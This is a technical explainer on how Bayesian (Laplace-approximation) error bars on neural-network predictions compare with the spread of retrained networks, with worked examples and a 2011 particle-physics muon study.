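# Bayesian error bars and the spread of retrained neural networks

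## Two ways to put an error bar on a network's prediction

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A computer sets the weights by fitting the function to examples. The fitted function then makes predictions from new inputs, such as the price of a house from its size and location, or the probability that a detector has mislabelled a particle. Many settings of the weights fit the examples about equally well, but they can give different predictions for inputs that the examples do not cover. An error bar on a prediction measures how much those predictions differ.

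Researchers compute such error bars in two main ways. The Bayesian way assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights, given the data, and takes the spread of the predictions over those settings. The other way is to retrain the network many times and take the standard deviation of the resulting predictions. Some Bayesian approximations need only one trained network, whereas retraining may take a hundred, so it matters whether the Bayesian error bars agree with those from retraining, and where they don't.

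### From training to a distribution over weights

In the standard design, which Arbel, Pitas and colleagues (2023), in *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks*, set out for statisticians, a network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit adds up the outputs of the previous layer, each multiplied by a weight, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. A loss function measures how far the network's predictions lie from the observed outcomes. Training starts from random weights w and moves them downhill in small steps,

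w ← w − η ∇L(w),

where L is the loss, ∇L its gradient and η the step size. With large data sets, each step uses only a random batch of the examples. Two people who train the same network on the same data, but with different random numbers, will therefore usually end up with different weights.

The Bayesian calculation uses the statistical meaning of the common loss functions, which Zhong, Huang and Lee (2011) explain for particle physicists in *A program for the Bayesian Neural Network in the ROOT framework*. If outcomes have a Gaussian scatter around the network's output, the sum of squared errors is, up to constants, the negative logarithm of the probability of the data. For yes-or-no outcomes, the corresponding loss is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigned to what happened. In both cases, a low loss means a high likelihood p(D|w), the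 probability of the data D if the weights w are right.

The other ingredient is the prior p(w), a distribution over the weights before any data come in. The usual choice is a Gaussian centred on zero, which amounts to assuming that weights are probably small. Its negative logarithm adds a penalty proportional to the square of each weight, and this penalty is the familiar device of weight decay, which practitioners use to stop networks from fitting the noise in their examples. Bayes' theorem combines the two ingredients into the posterior:

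p(w|D) = p(D|w) p(w) / p(D).

Training with weight decay looks for the peak of this distribution and throws the rest away. Bayesian prediction keeps the rest. It averages the predictions of all weight settings in proportion to their posterior probability, a step called marginalisation:

p(y|x,D) = ∫ p(y|x,w) p(w|D) dw.

Here x is a new input and y is its unknown outcome. If all the reasonably probable weight settings give nearly the same prediction at x, uncertainty about the weights hardly affects the prediction. If they disagree, the predictive distribution is wide.

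Nobody can solve this integral exactly for a realistic network. Multiplying the likelihood by the prior is easy for one setting of the weights, but the integral requires a sum over all settings, as does the normalising constant p(D). According to Zhong and colleagues, even a small network with a few inputs and one hidden layer has around a hundred weights, so a grid with ten values per weight would have 10¹⁰⁰ points. There is also no convenient formula for the integral, because the weights enter the network nonlinearly. The posterior is high-dimensional and highly non-convex (Jospin, Laga and colleagues, 2020, *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks*), so it can have many separate peaks.

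Three approximations recur in the literature:

- The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior by a Gaussian centred on the best-fit weights, with a width set by the curvature of the loss there. Where the loss rises steeply the Gaussian is narrow, and where it is flat the Gaussian is wide. Together with a linearised network, it yields an error bar from a single training run.
- Variational inference picks a simple family of distributions, often an independent Gaussian for each weight, and adjusts it by optimisation until it lies as close as possible to the posterior. Every weight now needs a mean and a width, which doubles the number of quantities to fit, as Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, observe. Independent Gaussians also cannot represent weights that compensate for one another.
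- Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) moves through the space of weights along paths guided by the gradient, in such a way that the places it visits follow the posterior if it runs long enough. It is very costly, and for large networks its main use is as a reference against which researchers check cheaper methods.

### Ignorance of the weights and noise in the outcomes

The width of p(y|x,D) combines two kinds of uncertainty. If a worn die that may no longer be fair lands on six in 10 of 60 rolls, the best estimate of the chance of a six is 1/6, with a standard error of about 0.05. After 6,000 rolls and 1,000 sixes, the standard error falls to about 0.005. This uncertainty is called epistemic because it comes from not knowing the die, and more rolls reduce it. The remaining uncertainty, called aleatoric, is noise in the outcomes. Even someone who knew the exact chance of a six could not tell whether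 the next roll would be one.

For a network, the law of total variance separates the two:

Var(y|x,D) = E[Var(y|x,w)] + Var(E[y|x,w]),

where the outer average and the outer variance run over the posterior for w. The first term is the noise that would remain if the weights were known. The second term is the epistemic part, and its square root is the Bayesian error bar.

The line between the two depends partly on the model. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) gives the example of a die. Someone with enough microscopic information could predict the roll, so it is random only relative to a coarser description. By contrast, under standard quantum mechanics, no extra information would remove the randomness of radioactive decay. This distinction doesn't matter when comparing error bars, provided that both sides use the same model.

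*Practical Confidence and Prediction Intervals* (Heskes, 1996) makes the same distinction in older terms. It splits the gap between an observed outcome and a network's output into the network's error in predicting the average outcome and the noise around that average. A confidence interval covers only the network's error, while a prediction interval covers both. The epistemic error bar and the spread of retrained networks both correspond to confidence intervals. When the network's output is itself a probability, the error bar applies to that probability, as in "a 20% chance, give or take 2 points", and not to whether the event happens.

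### Four ways to retrain

Train M networks and let fₘ(x) be the prediction of network m at the input x, with f̄(x) the average over all of them. The retraining spread is

s(x) = √[ Σₘ (fₘ(x) − f̄(x))² / (M − 1) ].

Jospin and colleagues use the same arithmetic to summarise networks whose weights come from a posterior. The two error bars differ only in where the weights come from. For retrained networks, that depends on what changes between training runs.

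| Version | What changes between trainings | Variation in the spread |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | Starting weights, and usually the order of the examples | Chance in the training procedure |
| Bootstrap ensemble | Examples, resampled with replacement; usually starting weights too | Chance in training, plus an estimate of the variation between data sets |
| Replica fits | Fresh simulated noise on the measured outcomes; often starting weights too | Response of the fit to measurement noise, plus any chance in training |
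| Fresh data | A new independent data set and new starting weights | Chance in training and the actual variation between data sets |

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, split the total variance of a prediction into two parts. The first is the variance due to the random seed (the number that fixes all random choices in training), averaged over data sets. The second is the variance between data sets, after averaging over seeds. A deep ensemble trains every member on the same data, so its spread omits the second part entirely. Adding members makes the estimate more precise, but it still doesn't estimate the total variance.

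Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, measured the spread due to data and the spread due to seeds on four classification tasks. They trained several networks with different seeds on each of several reweighted copies of the data. On average, the data part was 0.21 times the seed part for CIFAR-10 (a set of small photographs), 0.42 times for news articles, 0.50 times for ImageNet (a much larger image collection), and 0.55 times for a set of only 900 skin images. These are ratios of mutual information, not standard deviation. Mutual information here measures how much one would learn about the label by knowing the weights, and for small spreads it is proportional to variance. If the spreads are small, then, varying only the seed would give a standard deviation roughly 10% to 20% below the bootstrap total, which may itself be too low.

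The bootstrap treats the available data as a stand-in for the population and draws new data sets from it with replacement. Heskes notes that each resampled set leaves out about 37% of the original examples, and he uses those to decide when to stop training. Jain and Bates instead give every example a random positive weight, so none is left out entirely. Neither method can produce an example unlike those already in the data set.

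Replica fits come from particle physics, where physicists use them to determine, among other things, how quarks and gluons share a proton's momentum. *The Monte Carlo replica method* (2024) describes drawing sets of simulated measurements from a Gaussian centred on the actual measurements, with the experiment's own uncertainties as its width, and then finding the best fit to each set. Unlike the bootstrap, this method keeps every measurement and changes only its value, and it requires the size of the noise as an input. *Propagating data noise through the fit* (2026) reports as well established that replica fits reproduce the posterior exactly when the model is linear in its parameters, and depart from it when the model is nonlinear, as neural networks are in their weights.

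Only training on fresh, independent data varies everything that could have turned out differently. In practice this requires a simulator that can produce new data sets. Jiménez and colleagues did it for an artificial curve with one input, drawing 20 data sets and training with 10 random initialisations on each. The spread of these networks was larger than that of a ten-member deep ensemble, and larger than the epistemic uncertainty from every other method they tried, including bootstrap ensembles. For real data they suggest cutting the data set into separate pieces and training on each, but each network then learns from less data, so the spread is that of a smaller experiment than the one performed.

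A reported "spread of retrained networks" can therefore be any of four quantities. A Bayesian error bar that looks too wide compared with the spread of a deep ensemble might look about right compared with the spread of networks trained on fresh data.

### Belief about one data set, variation over many

The two error bars also rest on different notions of probability. Bayesians use probability to measure belief, while frequentists use it only for what happens over many repetitions. The international guide to measurement uncertainty, JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), adopts the Bayesian view and explains it with a bet. A person believes in an event to degree one half if they would be equally happy to win a small sum if it happens or the same sum if it doesn't. In *Position*, Melev and Kauermann (2025) explain that Bayesians hold the data fixed and treat the weights as random,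 while frequentists hold the true parameters fixed and treat the data, and any estimate computed from them, as random.

A posterior describes which weights are credible given the one data set, while a retraining spread describes how far the estimate would move if someone repeated the work. The two error bars need not be equal. For instance, the posterior depends explicitly on a prior and doesn't involve a random seed. Training an ensemble may still reach several of the posterior's peaks, because different starting weights can lead to different minima of the loss. But how often training reaches each peak need not match that peak's posterior probability.

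Still, there is good reason to expect the two methods to agree in favourable cases. In a regular model (roughly, a smooth one with a fixed number of parameters that the data can determine), the prior matters less as data accumulate. The posterior approaches a Gaussian around the best fit, and its width approaches the spread of best fits across repeated data sets. Jain and Bates illustrate this with a two-parameter logistic regression, comparing 100 posterior samples with 100 bootstrap fits. The two sets of curves look very similar, and the uncertainties computed from them agree closely.

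Melev and Kauermann object that in machine learning the data set is at best about as large as the number of weights and often much smaller, which makes the large-data result "limited, if not void". They seem right about what the theorem guarantees, but the two error bars could still agree for a particular network, and finding out requires measuring them.

### Reading a comparison

The relative uncertainty of a prediction is its error bar divided by the predicted value. An error bar of 0.01 is a relative uncertainty of 5% on a predicted probability of 0.20 and 50% on a predicted probability of 0.02. For quantities that cannot be negative, a relative uncertainty above 100% is a warning sign, because a symmetric error bar then extends below zero.

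Two error bars can agree and both be wrong. To test an error bar, we measure its coverage, which is how often the interval contains the true value when the experiment is repeated. If the errors are Gaussian and centred on the truth, intervals of one standard deviation either side should contain the true value about 68% of the time. If every network makes the same mistake, the spread can be small and the coverage terrible. This happens in an artificial example from Jiménez and colleagues, where part of the true curve oscillates too quickly for the networks to fit, yet the deep ensemble's epistemic uncertainty is small in that same region.

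A retraining spread also has an error bar of its own, since it comes from a finite number of networks. For M independent, normally distributed predictions, JCGM give the relative error of an estimated standard deviation as approximately

1/√(2(M − 1)).

That is 7% for 100 networks and 24% for 10. For four networks, the number that Jain and Bates had the compute to train on ImageNet, it is 42% by the exact formula. Even if a Bayesian error bar were exactly right, its ratio to the spread of 10 networks would fall between about 0.8 and 1.3 in two cases out of three. With 100 networks the range narrows to between 0.93 and 1.08, so a ratio of 1.5 needs an explanation other than sampling error. Testing at thousands of inputs does not solve the problem, because the spread at every input comes from the same M networks. If they happen to lie unusually close together, the spread can be too small over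 a whole region of inputs.

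## How the Laplace error bar is computed

Computing the Laplace error bar requires one trained network, one matrix and one gradient for each new prediction. The physicist David MacKay developed the method for neural networks in the early 1990s. Shortly before, Denker and leCun had pursued a similar aim in *Transforming Neural-Net Output Levels to Probability Distributions*, where they computed the mean and variance of the outputs consistent with the training data. MacKay's *Bayesian Non-linear Modeling for the Prediction Competition* gives a compact account of the method for predicted quantities such as energy use, and Zhong and colleagues give one for predicted probabilities.

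A network that predicts a probability p first computes an unbounded number h, the logit, and then squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1 with the sigmoid function:

p = 1/(1 + e⁻ʰ).

A logit of 0 means a probability of 0.5, and a logit of −1.386 means 0.20. The method computes an error bar on h and converts it into one on p only at the end.

### A Gaussian around the best fit

The first step is ordinary training with weight decay. It minimises

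M(w) = Σₙ ℓₙ(w) + (α/2) Σᵢ wᵢ²,

where ℓₙ is the cross-entropy loss on example n. The prior strength α is one over the variance of the Gaussian prior, M is the negative logarithm of the posterior up to a constant, and ŵ will stand for the best-fit weights.

The second step looks at how sharply M rises around ŵ. At a minimum the slope is zero, so the leading term is quadratic:

M(w) ≈ M(ŵ) + ½ (w − ŵ)ᵀ A (w − ŵ).

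Here A is the Hessian of M, the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the weights. The posterior is proportional to e⁻ᴹ, so with this quadratic form it becomes a Gaussian with mean ŵ and covariance matrix A⁻¹.

The first approximation is this Gaussian, which has the right curvature at the peak but may have the wrong width further out, and ignores any other peaks. Titterington, in *Bayesian Methods for Neural Networks and Related Models*, describes how to include other peaks by putting a Gaussian on each one found and combining them with weights. Most users fit only one peak. Raha, Khare and Patra (2026), in *Optimality of Sub-network Laplace Approximations*, recommend reading the result as a local description of the uncertainty around one trained solution, since no general theory guarantees more.

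Real networks pose a further difficulty. Faller and Martin (2025), in *Low Rank Based Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation*, point out that training usually ends at a saddle point, where M still curves downwards in some directions. The exact Hessian would then assign negative variances to some combinations of weights. The usual cure is the Gauss-Newton matrix. For an example with outcome yₙ (0 or 1), the chain rule gives

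∇∇ℓₙ = pₙ(1 − pₙ) gₙgₙᵀ + (pₙ − yₙ) ∇∇hₙ,

where gₙ is the gradient of the logit with respect to the weights. The Gauss-Newton matrix keeps the first term and drops the second, so that

A ≈ Σₙ pₙ(1 − pₙ) gₙgₙᵀ + αI,

with I the identity matrix. No direction now has a curvature below α, and A always has an inverse. Dropping the second term changes nothing if the logit is linear in the weights. It also does little harm if the residuals pₙ − yₙ scatter evenly around zero, so that their contributions largely cancel. A badly fitting network offers no such assurance.

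Zhong and colleagues' formula for this matrix omits the prior term αI, although their definition of A includes the prior. The omission hardly matters for weights that the data determine well. But without the prior, a combination of weights that affects none of the training predictions would have zero curvature, and so infinite variance.

### From the weights to the prediction

For a new input x, the third step replaces the network by a straight-line approximation around the best fit,

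h(x; w) ≈ h(x; ŵ) + gᵀ(w − ŵ),

where g is the gradient of the logit at x. A weighted sum of Gaussian variables is itself Gaussian, so h has its mean at the ordinary prediction and variance

σ_h² = gᵀA⁻¹g.

The gradient measures how strongly each weight affects this prediction, and A⁻¹ measures how far the weights can move, individually and together, without making the fit much worse. Two weights may each be very uncertain while their sum is well known. If the prediction depends only on the sum, its error bar is small.

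A University of Edinburgh course note on logistic regression, where the logit is exactly linear in the weights, explains that the prediction depends only on the single number h. The integral over every weight in the model therefore reduces to an integral over one variable, which a computer can evaluate to high precision.

For a neural network, the straight line is a second approximation. One can avoid it by drawing random weights from the Gaussian and running the actual network with each draw. laplax, a current software library for the Laplace approximation, describes both options. Sampling often works worse. Edeling and Coveney (2026), in *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, trained a small network on 1,000 noisy points from a sum of two sine waves. When they ran sampled weights through the network, the average prediction drifted away from the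 data and the intervals became too wide. The linearised version stayed centred on the trained network's prediction, with much narrower intervals.

Faller and Martin help to explain this by noting that the Gauss-Newton matrix is the exact Hessian of the linearised network. Using that matrix and then sampling from the full network therefore takes the width from one model and the predictions from another. Using the linearised network for both is at least consistent.

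The last step converts h into a probability, p. Applying the sigmoid to h − σ_h and h + σ_h gives the lower and upper ends of the bar. This conversion is exact because the sigmoid always increases. If 68% of the distribution of h lies between the two original ends, then 68% of the distribution of p lies between the converted ends. The bar becomes lopsided because the sigmoid is curved, and it never extends below 0 or above 1.

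When σ_h is small, the curvature of the sigmoid hardly matters and a simpler rule will do. The slope of the sigmoid is dp/dh = p(1 − p), so σ_p ≈ p(1 − p)σ_h. Dividing by p gives the relative uncertainty:

σ_p/p ≈ (1 − p)σ_h.

For rare outcomes, 1 − p is close to 1, so the error bar on the logit, σ_h, nearly equals the relative uncertainty of the probability. The next term in the expansion makes the upper error bar on the probability longer than the lower one by about p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)σ_h². This difference grows with the square of σ_h, while the bar's length grows in proportion to σ_h, so the asymmetry matters mainly when the error bar is large.

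### An example with two weights

A simple example is the model h = w₀ + w₁x, with best-fit weights w₀ = −1.386 and w₁ = 0. The predicted probability is 0.20 at every x. We assume the covariance matrix A⁻¹ is diagonal, with variances of 0.01 for w₀ and 0.04 for w₁.

These numbers could plausibly come from a data set of 625 training examples, 125 of them positive, where x has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5 and the same average for positives and negatives. Each example contributes p(1 − p) = 0.16 to the curvature for w₀, for a total of 100. The curvature for w₁ is 100 times the mean of x², which is 0.25, giving 25. If the prior is weak enough to ignore, inverting these curvatures gives variances of 0.01 and 0.04.

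The gradient of h with respect to the two weights is g = (1, x), so

σ_h² = 0.01 + 0.04x².

| x | σ_h | Range of p from h ± σ_h | Relative uncertainty, (1 − p)σ_h | Moderated output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.185 to 0.217 | 8% | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.167 to 0.238 | 18% | 0.202 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.084 to 0.406 | 80% | 0.236 |

At x = 1, two standard deviations from the centre of the data, the bar extends 0.038 upwards and 0.033 downwards, so a symmetric bar would be a fair summary. At x = 5, ten standard deviations out, it extends 0.206 upwards and 0.116 downwards. The small-error rule still gives the average of the two lengths almost exactly, but "0.20, give or take 0.16" would be a poor description, because the quantity could easily be 0.40 and is very unlikely to be as low as 0.04.

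The final column shows what MacKay called the moderated output. So far the prediction has been the probability at the best-fit weights. Marginalisation replaces it with the average probability over the distribution of h. Faller and Martin use the standard approximation to this average,

p̄ ≈ 1/(1 + e^(−κh)), with κ = 1/√(1 + πσ_h²/8).

The factor κ is always less than 1, so it moves the logit towards 0 and the probability towards 0.5, and the effect is stronger where the error bar is larger. At x = 5 the best-fit prediction of 0.20 becomes 0.236. The moderated output never crosses 0.5, so moderation changes how confident the prediction is but not which of the two outcomes is predicted to be more likely.

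The moderated output is a single probability suitable for betting on the next case, not an error bar. An output of 0.236 could come from a best fit of 0.20 with high uncertainty or a best fit of 0.236 with very little. Comparing the Laplace method with retrained networks therefore also requires σ_h or the converted bar.

### Choosing the prior strength

The prior hardly mattered in the example. But if all 625 examples had been at x = 0, the data would contain no information about w₁, and its posterior variance would equal the prior variance, 1/α. With α = 1, σ_h at x = 5 would be about 5, and the bar on the probability would run from 0.002 to 0.97. With α = 4, σ_h would be about 2.5. Where the data contain so little information, the user's choice of α determines the error bar, even if the user chose α by habit.

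MacKay's answer was to let the data choose α. The quantity to maximise is the evidence, which is the probability of the data after averaging over all the weights that the prior allows:

p(D|α) = ∫ p(D|w) p(w|α) dw.

A very small α spreads the prior over a huge range of weights, most of which fit badly. A very large α rules out the weights that fit well. The evidence is greatest somewhere in between. With the same Gaussian approximation as before, and k weights in total, its logarithm is

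log p(D|α) ≈ −M(ŵ) + (k/2) log α − ½ log det A + constant.

Setting the derivative with respect to α to zero, while holding the curvature from the data fixed, gives the condition that MacKay uses:

1/α = Σᵢ ŵᵢ² / γ, where γ = k − α Tr(A⁻¹).

γ measures how many weights the data determine well. A direction in weight space with curvature λ from the data alone adds λ/(λ + α) to γ. This term is nearly 1 when the data dominate and nearly 0 when the prior does. So the rule sets the prior variance to the sum of the squared weights divided by the number of directions the data have determined. Since ŵ and A both depend on α, the program alternates between training and updating α until the values stop changing.

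For the two-weight model with its original data and one prior for both weights, the sum of squares is 1.92 and γ is close to 2, so the rule gives α ≈ 1. Adding 1 to curvatures of 100 and 25 narrows the error bars in the table by at most 2%.

Networks usually get several prior strengths. In Zhong and colleagues' program, the weights leaving each input share one α, since some inputs matter more than others. The weights leaving the hidden layer share another, and the constant terms have their own. MacKay used the same idea to switch off irrelevant inputs, with 28 such constants per network, in a 1993 competition to predict a building's energy use. He won by a wide margin. When he continued training with only three constants, the error on held-out data rose by 5% to 30% in most cases. On the competition's test data, the advantage of using 28 constants was smaller, and for hot water, one of the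 three targets in the first part, the simpler prior did slightly better. The organisers had not asked for error bars, so his win supports the evidence method as a way to control overfitting but hardly tests the error bars it produces.

The method still has two weaknesses. It treats the best α as known, which Titterington classes as empirical Bayes, and so ignores the uncertainty that integrating over α would include. MacKay also warns that maximising over many constants at once can give values unrepresentative of the distribution as a whole. In the competition he could not compute the evidence reliably enough to rank whole networks by it, so he ranked them by their error on held-out data and averaged the predictions of the best. The rule for α is still in use despite these weaknesses, and Edeling and Coveney set their prior variance in 2026 with the same equation, applied to a small number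 of directions in weight space.

### Why the bar grows where training inputs are sparse

The value of gᵀA⁻¹g depends on where the training examples lie, because their positions determine A. Williams, Qazaz and colleagues worked out this dependence in *On the Relationship Between Bayesian Error Bars and the Input Data Density* for regression models that are linear in their weights, where the Laplace formula is exact for a given prior and noise level.

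Start with a single input x. Let τ² be the variance of the noise in the outcomes, and let r be the variance that the prior gives to the model's output at x, divided by τ². After n observations at x, the variance of the output due to uncertain weights is

τ² r/(1 + nr).

Suppose the prior standard deviation is ten times the noise standard deviation τ, so r = 100. A single observation cuts the variance from 100τ² to 0.99τ². With many observations, the variance approaches τ²/n, the variance of an average of n measurements, and the prior has almost no effect.

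An observation also narrows the bar at neighbouring inputs. How far this effect extends depends on how strongly the prior correlates the outputs at different inputs. If the prior makes the output at x independent of the outputs at every training input, the bar at x stays at its prior width. Williams and colleagues also prove that, for these models, adding data never widens the bar at any input.

In a region with many observations, they derive an approximate law,

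σ²(x) ≈ τ² / (N ρ(x) V(x)),

where N is the number of training examples, ρ(x) the density of training inputs around x, and V(x) the volume of input space over which the model effectively averages. The denominator is roughly the number of examples that have a say in the prediction. Averaged over the training inputs themselves, the variance is τ²γ/N, with the same γ as in the evidence method, so models with more well-determined weights have wider bars.

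To check the law, Williams and colleagues drew 1,000 inputs from a density with two humps and computed the error bars of three models with 16 basis functions each. They also trained a neural network with two hidden units on 200 points. In all four cases, a plot of one over the variance had nearly the same shape as the density. However, the law holds only where data are plentiful, because where data are sparse the model relies on distant examples. Where the law does hold, the noise in the outcomes is much larger than the uncertainty about the weights.

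They also warn that the error bar can be too small near an isolated data point. A model that assumes the same noise everywhere estimates the noise level mainly from regions with many data points. A single observation elsewhere then reduces the error bar there to about that level.

For yes-or-no outcomes, the corresponding calculation depends on the number of positives. A region with n examples and a roughly constant probability p has a logit variance of about 1/(n p(1 − p)). By the small-error rule, the relative uncertainty is then

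σ_p/p ≈ √((1 − p)/(np)),

and np is the expected number of positive examples. In the two-weight model, the 125 positives give √(0.8/125) = 8% at the centre of the data, as in the table. If only 2% of the 625 examples were positive, the relative uncertainty would be 28%. A region can thus be full of data and still leave a small probability poorly determined.

Far from the data, the Laplace error bar depends on the prior and the choice of nonlinear function as well as on the absence of data. In the two-weight example, σ_h grows in proportion to x without limit. In a network with hyperbolic tangent hidden units, each unit flattens out at ±1, so the gradient stops growing and the bar levels off.

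### Networks with millions of weights

MacKay's networks had at most a few hundred weights, so he could compute A and invert it directly. For a network with 1.7 million weights, A is a symmetric matrix with about 1.5 trillion distinct entries, and the work of inverting it grows as the cube of the number of weights. Most recent research on the method is about ways to avoid working with the full matrix.

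The older shortcuts keep only the diagonal of A, or replace each layer's block with a product of two small matrices (the Kronecker-factored approximation). Another treats only the last layer's weights as uncertain, and Gillis and Trappenberg report that most practical versions now use this last-layer method. All of these shortcuts give up some accuracy for speed, as *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features* (2026) notes when it proposes a refinement of the last-layer method.

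Raha and colleagues prove that if only a subset of the weights can vary, the average predictive variance is never larger than that of the full Laplace method, and that it rises towards the full value as the subset grows. In the two-weight model, freezing w₁ at its best fit makes σ_h 0.1 everywhere and reduces the relative uncertainty at x = 5 from 80% to 8%. A last-layer error bar freezes all the weights outside the last layer, so a match between it and the spread of retrained networks does not show that the full Laplace error bar would match too.

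The error bar depends heavily on which subset of weights is kept. A popular rule keeps the weights with the largest individual posterior variances. However, a weight usually has a large variance because it hardly affects the predictions on the training data, and such a weight contributes little to the error bar at similar inputs. Faller and Martin found that this rule gave a predictive variance of zero on all their regression data sets. Raha and colleagues do the opposite and keep the weights with the largest average squared gradients. Under certain symmetry assumptions, they prove that for large data sets this is the best subset of its size and the popular rule's subset is the worst. The new rule also did better in their experiments, on networks with up to 1.73 million weights, and a variant that accounts for correlations between weights did better still on the largest network.

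Other researchers keep a few combinations of weights instead of a few individual weights. Faller and Martin derive the combinations that best reproduce the full Laplace variances for a given set of inputs, and find that fewer than 1% as many combinations as weights can be enough. Computing these combinations exactly requires the matrix that the method is meant to avoid, so they also offer an approximate version. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, 120 approximate combinations lowered the cross-entropy on test images from 0.293 for the best-fit network to 0.248, while subsets of 120 individual weights left it at 0.292. *Stochastic Lanczos Quadrature for Computational Uncertainty in Linear Algebra* (2026) reports a much smaller gap between the two approaches on the same images, for a network with 11,878 weights. The best 120 combinations scored 0.254 and 120 individual weights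 scored 0.261, with standard errors of about 0.004.

In both lines of work, "best" means best for inputs like those used to choose the weights or combinations. These guarantees do not cover unusual inputs, where a direction that has no effect on typical inputs can account for most of the error bar.

Edeling and Coveney keep the directions of greatest curvature. For a direction in which the average loss per example has curvature λ, the posterior variance is 1/(βλ + 1/σ₀²), where σ₀² is the prior variance and β sets the weight of the data. In the ordinary posterior, β is proportional to the number of examples N. The data determine the directions of greatest curvature best, so these have the smallest variances, and the resulting intervals were narrow. In the sine-wave test with 1,000 examples, linearised intervals of ±2 standard deviations computed from 50 directions contained only about 40%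 of held-out observations.

Edeling and Coveney respond by dropping the factor N from β, after which two to four directions were enough to reach the intended coverage in their regression tests. But the low figure of 40% need not mean that the ordinary posterior was wrong. Their intervals appear to be confidence intervals, which do not include the noise in the held-out observations. Williams and colleagues' average gives a variance of at most 5% of the noise variance for 50 directions and 1,000 examples. Two standard deviations are then about 0.45 of the noise's standard deviation, and even a perfect interval of that width would contain only about a third of the noisy observations. Without the factor N, the error bar no longer shrinks as data accumulate. It may be a useful guide to where new observations will fall, but it isn't an estimate of how far retrained networks would scatter.

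## The 2011 muon test against 100 retrained networks

In 2011, Zhong and colleagues compared the Laplace error bar with the spread of 100 retrained networks, on a problem small enough for an ordinary computer. The two agreed well where the relative uncertainty was below about 30%. Above that, the Laplace bar tended to be too wide.

The comparison was part of an extension to TMVA, a collection of methods for classifying particle collisions from many measured quantities. Physicists need such methods because they look for ever smaller signals in ever larger data sets and must extract as much information as they can (Höcker, Speckmayer and colleagues, 2007, *TMVA Toolkit for Multivariate Data Analysis with ROOT*). Most physicists used neural networks to separate signal from background, but Zhong and colleagues wanted a tool for fitting probabilities. The usual tool, a histogram, requires an arbitrary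 choice of bins, and every additional variable multiplies the number of bins. Zhong and colleagues therefore gave TMVA's network a cross-entropy loss, weight decay with automatically chosen strengths, and error bars.

### Muons that pass by luck

A muon is a heavier relative of the electron. Some muons from proton collisions come from the decay of particles such as the W boson and usually travel alone. Others come from the decay of heavy quarks and usually travel inside a spray of particles. In many searches for new physics, physicists want only the lone muons, so they apply an isolation cut. In this study, a muon passed the cut if the other particles in a narrow cone around it had a total transverse momentum (momentum perpendicular to the beam) below 15% of its own.

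Some muons from heavy quarks pass the cut by luck, and the network estimates the probability p that one will. In a January 2011 talk, *Bayesian Neural Network and its application in ATLAS*, Zhong shows how physicists at the ATLAS detector used such a probability. They counted muons that failed the cut and gave each a weight of p/(1 − p), the expected number of passing muons for every failing one. In one search, this method predicted 141 ± 15 background events, and the physicists observed 149. Since p/(1 − p) equals eʰ, where h is the logit, the error bar on the logit is roughly the relative uncertainty of the weight.

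A single average for p won't work because the chance of passing differs between the two samples. In simulated collisions, Zhong and colleagues found that 33.3% of the muons passed in events selected for one muon, but only 19.8% in events with two muons of the same charge. They attribute the difference to two quantities that affect the chance of passing and are distributed differently in the two samples: the muon's transverse momentum and a measure of roughly the total transverse momentum of everything in the event. If p depends on these quantities in the same way in both samples, a network can learn that dependence from the single muons and apply it to the pairs.

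### The network and its average prediction

Zhong and colleagues trained the network on about 50,000 simulated single muons, each labelled 1 if it passed the cut and 0 if it failed. The network had two inputs, one hidden layer of ten units and a sigmoid output, for a total of 41 weights including the constant terms. Their grouping rule gave these weights five separate prior strengths. Training took about seven minutes.

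They then applied the network to 30,764 muons from the same-charge pairs. The predicted probabilities added up to 6,077 expected passes, and 6,093 muons passed. The gap of 16 is small compared with the counting noise of about 70. The flat 33.3% rate would have given more than 10,000 expected passes, so the network corrected almost all of the difference between the samples.

This is a good result for the average prediction, but it is weak evidence about the error bars. Errors can cancel in the sum when predictions are too high for some muons and too low for others, and muons in sparse regions contribute little to the sum.

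### One error bar against a hundred networks

To test the error bars, Zhong and colleagues trained another 100 networks with the same layout. Each had a different training sample and a different random seed, so the spread of their predictions includes variation between training samples. For every muon in the pairs, the researchers computed the original network's upper and lower error bars and the standard deviation of the 100 predictions.

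A histogram of the ratio of each error bar to the standard deviation, with upper and lower bars treated separately, showed that the error bars were generally consistent with the standard deviations. The 30% figure comes from a second plot, on logarithmic scales, of the relative uncertainty from the Laplace method against that from the 100 networks.

Muons with relative uncertainties above 30% must lie in thinly populated parts of the input space. By the counting rule for yes-or-no outcomes, a relative uncertainty of 30% on a probability of 0.20 corresponds to about nine passing muons among 44 in the region that determines the prediction. With 41 weights and 50,000 examples, the Laplace formulas give an uncertainty of at most about 4% for a typical muon from the training sample. The good agreement therefore extends to uncertainties well above the typical one.

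It is harder to judge how good the agreement was. Logarithmic scales suit a comparison of ratios, but if the axes cover several factors of ten, a bar that is 20% too wide lies barely off the diagonal. The histogram compares lopsided bars with a symmetric standard deviation, so the two can differ even when the bars are correct. If the best-fit probability is 0.20 and the logits of the retrained networks have exactly the Gaussian distribution that the Laplace method predicts, with σ_h = 1, the upper bar is 1.26 times the standard deviation of the networks' probabilities and the lower bar is 0.71 times.

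Zhong and colleagues explain the over-estimate in one sentence but do not test the explanation. They mention Markov chain Monte Carlo, the family of sampling methods that includes HMC, as an alternative to the Laplace approximation. Running it on this small network would have shown whether the posterior itself was wider than the retraining spread, or only its Gaussian approximation.

### Two different denominators

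Part of the excess could come from how the plot defines relative uncertainty. For the Laplace method, Zhong and colleagues averaged the upper and lower error bars and divided by the best-fit probability. For the 100 networks, they divided the standard deviation by the mean prediction. When the uncertainty is large, this mean moves away from the best fit, as the moderated output does.

The size of the effect is easy to calculate under the same assumptions as before, with a best-fit probability of 0.20 and a Laplace approximation that describes the retrained networks perfectly:

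| σ_h | Laplace bar / best fit | Spread / mean prediction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 | 30% | 29% | 1.02 |
| 1 | 80% | 68% | 1.18 |
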